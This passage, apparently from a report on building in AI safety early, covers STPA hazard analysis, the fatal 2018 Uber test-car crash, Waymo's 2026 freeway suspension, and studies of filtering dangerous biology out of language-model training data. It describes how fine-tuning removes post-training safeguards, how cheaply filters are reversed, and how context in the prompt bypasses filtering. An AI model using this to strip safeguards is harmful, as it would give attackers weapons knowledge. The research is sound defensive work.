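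In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by matching incidents to individual companies. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers found 1,901 AI incidents where the company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved, even in its next report. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

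These figures measure disclosure, and a company may foresee a harm without telling investors about it, especially when the harm would fall on other people. Disclosure can also overstate companies' foresight, because almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. A general warning such as "our AI may be inaccurate" does not help an engineer choose a safeguard.

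### From hazard to safeguard: a hospital triage assistant

An invented example shows how STPA can turn a general worry into a specific safeguard. A hospital plans an AI assistant for its emergency department. It will read each new patient's symptoms, heart rate, blood pressure and medical history, and propose an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (can wait). A nurse will confirm or change the level, which then determines the patient's place in the queue.

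The loss is that a patient dies or suffers an injury that prompt treatment would have prevented. The hazard is that someone who needs urgent care is waiting in the queue for people who don't. The assistant's main control action is to propose a level, and the four questions give these unsafe cases:

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the action is missing? | The assistant proposes no level for a confused patient who cannot describe her symptoms, and nobody puts her in a queue. |
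| What if the action is wrong? | The assistant proposes level 4 for a man who is having a heart attack. |
| What if the timing is wrong? | The assistant waits for a blood test before proposing a level, while the patient is bleeding internally. |
| What if it lasts too long? | A patient gets worse in the waiting room but keeps her original level. |

The assistant may propose level 4 for the man with the heart attack because of what it learned from the hospital's old records. Suppose the developers train it to predict the level that a nurse gave each past patient. If nurses often underestimated heart attacks in older people who felt tired but had no chest pain, the assistant will learn to do the same. Testing may not reveal the problem, because a test against the nurses' old decisions will count the repeated mistake as correct.

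The analysis therefore yields a data control: *the developers must label each past patient by the care that patient turned out to need, rather than the level a nurse assigned on arrival.* Emergency surgery or admission to intensive care within a day would be evidence of urgent need. These labels can also be wrong, since a patient who gave up waiting and collapsed at home might appear in the records as having needed no care. The developers would have to look for such cases, or leave them out, before training.

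The nurse is also a controller, and one unsafe action would be to leave a wrong level in place. This could easily happen if the screen shows only "level 4" and the queue is long, especially since people who check a mostly reliable system tend to stop looking closely. A confirmation button, like Google's delay, gives people a chance to step in but no information that would prompt them to.

This leads to a requirement for human oversight: *the nurse must examine the patient and enter a level before seeing the assistant's proposal, and the more urgent of the two levels must apply until a doctor has seen the patient.* The nurse then has to form an independent judgment, and any disagreement with the assistant shows up immediately. However, the rule will move more patients into the urgent queue, and if that queue becomes too long, the most seriously ill will wait longer. The hospital would need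 to estimate this effect from old records and perhaps hire more staff before adopting the rule.

### Hazards the analysis can miss

Analysts can examine only the uses they think of. In the Farsight study, participants most often said the hardest part of the task was imagining how people would use an application. A general-purpose system has almost endless possible uses, so the 2024 study by Rismani and colleagues restricted its analysis of image generators to particular ones, such as making a storyboard for a video. Narrowing the analysis makes it manageable but leaves other uses unexamined. People could find new uses even for the triage assistant. When beds are short, managers might start using its urgency levels to decide which patients to send home, although nobody has tested it for that purpose.

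STPA also works best when designers know what each component can do. They know this about a boiler, but developers discover some of a large model's abilities only after training, and later updates may add more. The same study found that losses can arise when retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes requiring that safeguards at least match the model's actual capabilities, and that the system detect any shortfall and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A developer can write this requirement before training, but must test the trained model to check whether it is met, and the tests may also miss an ability.

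Analysts' own assumptions cause further gaps. One Farsight participant realised they had been thinking only of American conditions and had never considered that a government might use the technology to monitor people's phones. The triage analysis above also assumes that everyone is honest. A patient with a sprained ankle could learn which symptoms the assistant treats as urgent and claim to have them, pushing sicker people down the queue. STPA can account for this once someone adds a dishonest patient to the diagram, but Rao and colleagues' figures suggest that developers seldom think of people who would misuse their systems.

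## Uber's test car: a human safeguard that was not designed to work

In the triage example, safety depended partly on a nurse who could overrule the software. Uber similarly relied on a person when it tested self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue. The operator in the driver's seat could have braked or steered at any moment, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

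The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors. It also lists Arizona's light regulation of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

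### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
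|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
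| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around it; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; car sounds an alert and begins a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. It had lost a little speed only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for objects of its type. For example, it normally assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or heading along the lane.

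The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber's designers had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

The designers also worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or a very sudden increase in braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not signal to her that it had begun.

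If the permitted level of braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, leaving any harder braking to the operator. The software therefore would not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that the streetlights were bright enough and that nothing blocked her view. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

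### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber arranged for them to switch off whenever its driving system was on. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

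Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17, automatic braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed considerably before hitting it.

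Uber had also reduced the number of operators in the car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while a second recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and installed a tablet that made recording easier. This allowed Uber to put more cars on the road. The operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and she had no colleague who might notice a hazard or object if she used a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people.

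A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors usually checked footage only after someone had reported a problem, so they probably missed other violations. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

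Each change had a practical reason, but nobody at Uber was responsible for considering them together. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people and had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was supposed to act as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

### What Uber could have known beforehand

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained operators on a closed course to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies as pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real jaywalkers during tests. Yet the designers of the car's path prediction had left this hazard out.

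An analyst could also have found the braking problem on paper. In STPA, the method Google adopted, analysts ask what happens if a controller fails to act. Three controllers could have braked in an emergency, but Uber had switched off Volvo's system, its own software would wait for the operator, and the operator would get no signal that the software was waiting. Anyone who drew a diagram of these controllers could have seen that the car would not brake in an emergency if the operator was distracted.

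The training course and the phone violations are fairly strong evidence of what Uber knew because they date from before the crash, although, as with Google's quota outage, it is easy to find the right scenario after the event. There was much less warning in Uber's accident record. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. If Uber had relied on its own accidents to identify the hazard to pedestrians, it would have had no clear evidence until someone was killed.

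Other facts were much harder to establish from the design. Engineers had to run the system to discover that its sensors would classify a woman with a bicycle in so many different ways within four seconds, although they could have started on a closed course. They also needed road tests to learn how often the car would brake for imaginary hazards if they removed the one-second delay.

But a design-stage analysis did not have to predict the exact error. The NTSB says developers should expect an experimental system to misclassify things. An analyst who expected occasional misclassification could have asked what else would stop the car and identified Volvo's brakes, a second operator or a lower speed.

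After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 operators. During the pause, its engineers fixed the radar problem by moving Uber's radars to another frequency, and they worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority. Uber could then leave Volvo's safeguards on. Neither company has published the cost of this work, but it would have had to be extremely high to outweigh a death and the loss of a test centre.

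Uber also gradually removed the braking delay and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. It changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would handle other hazards, because engineers had spent months fixing the faults that this crash exposed.

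When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and set up a separate safety department. Uber tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed after removing the delay.

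### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

Watching for a rare event is tiring, and people's *vigilance*, their ability to stay alert, tends to decline when nothing happens. They may also check a machine less than they should if it seems reliable, which researchers call *automation complacency*. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency among air traffic controllers, aircraft crews and people monitoring simulated industrial plants. It also notes that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

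*Automation bias* is a related tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. A complacent nurse does not look at the patient properly, while a nurse with automation bias may look, suspect a heart attack, and still accept the software's proposal that the patient can wait. Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate when the machine gives no signal. For example, if a self-driving car does not slow down, the person inside may take that as a sign that the road is clear.

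Improving the software can add less safety than expected if the operator misses a larger share of mistakes as they become rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the operator misses one in ten, so one goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the operator now sees so few that she misses half of them. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles, so the car and operator together are only twice as safe, although the software is ten times as reliable. If the company also removes the second operator because the software has improved, it could lose even that gain.

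The Tempe operator had completed the 11-mile test route 73 times in self-driving mode since her training. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. If emergencies occur at random moments, someone who looks away this often will be looking away at the start of about a third of them.

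The NTSB treats streaming a show as both a failure to do the job and a typical effect of complacency. Even if it was a deliberate breach that had little to do with the limits of human attention, Uber needed a safeguard that would still work when an operator broke the rule. It had already caught 18 people doing so.

The same difficulty affects ordinary drivers of cars that steer and control their own speed but need constant supervision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that monotony can exhaust drivers' attention and that many trust the technology too much.

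### What a person needs to oversee a machine

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Tempe crash helps show what effective oversight requires, because Uber met some of the necessary conditions and still had no working safeguard.

A supervisor first needs *information* about when the machine is in trouble. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg over several seconds, but the operator received no sign of this. Engineers could have displayed the uncertainty, although operators would soon have learned to ignore frequent warnings about harmless objects.

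She also needs *time* to use the information. The only alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. Even an alert at the start of the braking delay would have come just 1.2 seconds before the impact. A designer can check this in advance by adding up how long a person needs to notice a warning, understand it and act, then comparing that total with how early the machine can give the warning. If the warning would come too late, the design needs automatic protection or a slower car.

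The operator did have *authority*. She could take control immediately by braking, steering or pressing a knob, and her instructions told her to do so in an emergency. In other settings, a lack of authority is easier to overlook. For example, a nurse may have a button to override the triage software but avoid using it if managers question every override.

She also had *competence*. Uber had given her three weeks of training that covered emergency driving and the software's limits, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. The training did not prevent the crash because it could not keep her looking at the road.

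Finally, a supervisor needs a *manageable workload*. Merging two jobs gave the operator more to do, but for most of the trip she had almost nothing to do except watch. Too little work can damage attention as much as too much. Shorter shifts help, as does an active task, as in the triage rule that a nurse must choose a level before seeing the software's proposal. Uber later added a second person and an attention camera, which also help by making lapses more likely to be noticed.

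If any one of these conditions is weak, the safeguard can fail even when the others are met. Developers can test the whole safeguard before relying on it by staging failures on a closed course, without telling operators when to expect them, and counting how many the operators catch.

### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with no one in the driver's seat. There is therefore no supervisor who might get bored and miss a mistake, but the software and its automatic safeguards must handle every emergency on their own.

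Waymo says it reviews each new version of its software against approval guidelines. It also prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the risk of driving on public roads is not unreasonable. As one benchmark for avoiding collisions, it uses a model of a sober human driver whose eyes are always on the hazard, a demanding standard because real drivers are often less attentive.

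By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less common. Waymo calculated these figures, and adjusted the human rate to include injury crashes not reported to the police. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show how Waymo would do against sober, attentive ones.

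Independent evidence supports this. IIHS researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers. Crashes serious enough that a person would probably report them were 68 per cent less frequent overall, but only 35 per cent less frequent in San Francisco. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because it voluntarily provides its driverless mileage and other companies do not.

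This is a much better record than that of Uber's test programme, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of Waymo's safety method, because Waymo also had years more development, better technology and a different service. The human benchmarks used for Waymo's figures also cover surface streets but exclude freeways, a gap that became important in November 2026.

### The freeway suspension of November 2026

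On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved police vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a traffic break, in which police hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Its restrictions stay in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

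Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country but continued to carry passengers on surface streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix and Miami.

Construction closures are an obvious hazard of freeway driving, and Waymo had direct warning from similar incidents in May 2026. After those incidents, the DMV had imposed an earlier restriction and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but its cars entered construction zones again. Design-stage analysis could identify the hazard and suggest a safeguard, but Waymo learned that its repair was inadequate only when its cars met more closures. Cones, signs and temporary lanes can be arranged in so many ways that a repair may work at one site and fail at the next.

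Waymo's low injury figures could not reveal this problem either. A car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone creates a serious hazard but does not add to the count of injury crashes. To find such hazards before someone is hurt, a company has to record near misses and entries into closed lanes, and regulators need to see those records.

Waymo could withdraw its entire fleet from freeways because it operates the cars itself, much as the developer of a hosted model can withdraw a feature. The company still lost rides because of the pause. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company plans to continue testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars. Those specialists will have to stay alert while supervising software that rarely needs their help, so their employer will need to support them better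 than Uber supported its operator in Tempe.

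## Keeping dangerous biology out of a language model's training data

People who download an open-weight model can train its safeguards away, just as Uber switched off the automatic brakes that Volvo had built into Uber's test car. Some developers have therefore tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards unlocks little. Researchers have tested this mostly on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their experiments compare early and late safeguards more directly than the evidence from software engineering or self-driving cars does.

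Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including scientific papers on viruses and toxins. Much of this material is *dual-use*, meaning the same facts can help a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. A model could explain these facts to an attacker who would otherwise lack the expertise to use them.

Developers usually respond in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or by applying *unlearning*, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. A common explanation is that post-training adds a thin layer of new behaviour and leaves the knowledge underneath intact. Filters around the model don't help either, because someone running a downloaded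 copy can leave them out.

### Building the filter

O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, began with about 24,000 scientific papers that experts had selected as a stand-in for dangerous material. The papers are fairly harmless but cover related subjects.

A language model processed about 15,000 of these papers and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. A second round of checks left 6,178 terms. A simple program searched the training data, about 410 million documents, and flagged any document with at least two of the terms. Searching for words takes little compute, and nearly 92 per cent of the documents needed no further attention.

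In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers therefore trained a *classifier*, a small model that sorts documents into categories, on almost 200,000 labelled examples. They used it to recheck flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data.

The team compared several combinations of the two tools. Its "strong filter" discarded every document flagged by the keyword list alone. This removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36 per cent of the documents in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. The "weak filter" was identical until the final phase, when it added the classifier and removed only 4.96 per cent of the documents.

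The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Any large difference between them should therefore come from the choice of documents.

### Test scores before any tampering

To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868. They also prepared a harder version in which they never showed the model the four options together, and instead calculated the probability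 it assigned to each answer separately.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the model trained with the weak filter beat guessing by half as much as the unfiltered model did. General ability, measured as the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, hardly changed. In a blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team wrote that this surprised them because the keyword list had removed about a tenth of the data.

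For comparison, the researchers applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It worked about as well as filtering, doing slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the harder version. Filtering therefore had no clear advantage over this later safeguard against someone who can only type questions.

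### Resistance to further training

The two safeguards differed much more after the researchers trained the models further on the dual-use papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

The team also trained the models further on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biological threats. Companies often adapt open-weight models to their own documents in a similar way. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on dual-use biology did not rise. A company could therefore disable a safeguard added after pretraining and pass on the unprotected model without knowing it.

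These results fit the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it. But a very weak safeguard may still be weak after a tenfold improvement. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in the 2025 study would cost less than $100 in computing.

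That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training text, but O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining it to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP collections of papers and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be much harder to gather. Nobody has yet measured how much protection this difficulty gives. If the researchers are right, the filter mainly stops people who lack expertise and data, and does little against a well-informed group with a modest budget.

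### The cost of filtering and of retraining

Building the classifier and running the most thorough version of the filter, with the classifier active throughout, used 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. A single training run took about 15,600 processor-hours, or five days on 128 specialised chips. The team's computing contract for all its pretraining runs cost $476,000.

If the team had trained a model on unfiltered data and then decided to remove the biology, it would have had to filter the data and train again to get the benefit of the filter. That would have taken about 120 times as much computing as filtering would have added at the start, which happens to be close to the hundredfold ratio in Boehm's chart of software repairs. For a leading model, a second training run would be very expensive.

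Here, too, a cheaper method was available. Circuit breaking needs no second pretraining run, and it protected the model about as well against people who only typed questions. The high cost of retraining therefore matters most to developers who plan to publish their weights.

The figure of 0.83 per cent also excludes the specialists' work. Even if the whole $476,000 had paid for one training run, the filter's share would have been about $4,000, far less than the $200,000 other researchers spent on the WMDP material. Developers can reuse labelled papers for many models, but someone has to label a new set for each new subject.

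### What a filter does not prevent

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both trained further and given the relevant text.

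This weakness matters for models connected to a search engine. The researchers reply that a user who can search for a paper could also read it without the model's help. This is less convincing for a novice, who may find the right paper but need help understanding it.

O'Brien and colleagues also suggest why filtering works better on scientific knowledge than on tendencies such as toxic language. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no special facts, so a model can pick up these tendencies from almost any kind of text. In earlier experiments, other researchers found that removing toxic material from the training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate, even after safety training. One possible reason is that a model needs some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

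The team also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping this would make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone would. But the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, possibly because they still exposed the models to the subject's vocabulary.

All these results rely on WMDP-Bio, a proxy that tests only factual knowledge. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, equipment and the ability to recover from mistakes. A lower score therefore shows that the model has learned less about the subject, but not how much harder an attack has become.

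### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents discards useful text along with the harmful parts. An article about growing vegetables indoors might mention salmonella in one sentence and be harmless otherwise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant words and phrases. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

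Filtering individual tokens did less damage to a model's knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents, for the same loss of medical knowledge. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The effects of both methods grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

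The filtered models sometimes still answered medical questions, and one began with the false claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Rathi and Radford therefore tested whether they could teach the models to decline medical questions. Models trained with the most thorough token filter learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering learned the distinction poorly and refused many ordinary questions too.

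Their results on tampering are less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. In the largest models, undoing the token filter took 13 times as much further training as undoing a leading unlearning method, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The studies used different late safeguards and different measures of recovery, so the figures do not contradict each other. They suggest that the advantage of filtering early depends heavily on how the developer filters.

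### Unlearning during pretraining

Unlearning is usually applied after pretraining. In *DETER*, a paper from November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied it during pretraining instead. They again used medicine as a stand-in and first filtered out the documents with the most medical content. Then, at regular intervals, they adjusted the model to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This simple technique tends to damage a model's other abilities when applied after pretraining. Here the damage was limited, perhaps because ordinary training continued between the adjustments and kept reinforcing those abilities.

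In the largest model tested, with about a billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took more than 20 times as much medical text after filtering and suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone. With the same filter and a standard unlearning method applied after pretraining, it took only about 1.5 times as much. Both methods used the same amount of medical text for the suppression. The techniques differ in more than their timing, but this is still good evidence that pretraining is the better time to suppress a subject.

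The absolute amounts were small, though. The strongest version failed after about 2 million tokens, equal to 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining. It also weakened the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering alone did. The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, but nobody knows whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

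### The same method in protein models

Some of the most relevant models for biology are *protein language models*, which learn from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins instead of from ordinary language. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers typically publish the models' weights, and people with bad intentions might use them to help design a more dangerous virus.

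In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported training such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, after removing viral proteins from the data. The models did worse on tasks involving viral proteins and about as well on others. In the largest models, the broadest filter reduced performance on viral tasks more than narrower filters had in smaller models, and barely affected performance on other tasks.

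The safeguard did not last when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Performance recovered almost completely, and even for the largest model this took less than $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

Access to data probably explains part of the difference from O'Brien and colleagues' more optimistic account. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an attacker would not need to write or collect anything new. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control who can use the models or obtain the most sensitive data. Their results give some support for restricting data, because models trained without a particular family of viruses did not readily generalize to its proteins from those of other families.

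### What developers report doing

Several large developers say they filter harmful content from pretraining data, but they publish few details. In documentation for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues found no precise details in similar statements from other developers about what they had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

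In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing. They found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

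Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still fail to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The classifier that performed best on artificial documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to double-check documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer who checks only the classifier would not notice this problem before pretraining, so it makes sense to train a smaller model on the filtered data first.

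Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

### Was the early warning exaggerated?

A developer has to choose the training data before anyone can test what the model can do. If the model would never have helped a would-be attacker, filtering the data protects nobody. That case is the false alarm in the earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile.

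The best evidence that some warnings went too far is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work for eight weeks on five tasks that represented parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

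Only four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, so they overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

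However, the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. People with AI usually got further through each task, and 69 per cent of those growing cells succeeded, compared with 55 per cent without AI, although chance could explain that gap. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

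One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with stricter protections because the company "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain or make such weapons. The trial suggests that, for novices working alone, these protections were stricter than the model's abilities required. But Anthropic had to decide before the trial began, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since more skilled users or better tools could produce a larger effect.

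Later models are much more capable. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its higher threshold for new ones. It called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the higher threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would predict a sudden jump in ability.

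These are a company's judgements about its own models, and no published trial of similar size has tested whether novices do better with them in a laboratory. Still, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what people could do with late-2026 models. It is even less useful for choosing an open-weight model's training data now, since people may use that model for years. O'Brien and colleagues put the gap between the best hosted and open-weight models at only six to twelve months, so abilities that a company now keeps behind safeguards may soon appear in models that anyone can download.

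### The loss to legitimate biology

If the hazard turns out to be small, the main harm from filtering is that the model knows less biology, and the wasted computing hardly matters. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* included terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "virological surveillance", which appear in a great deal of useful medical research. Chen and colleagues found that when a filter is too aggressive, the model loses most in chemistry and biology.

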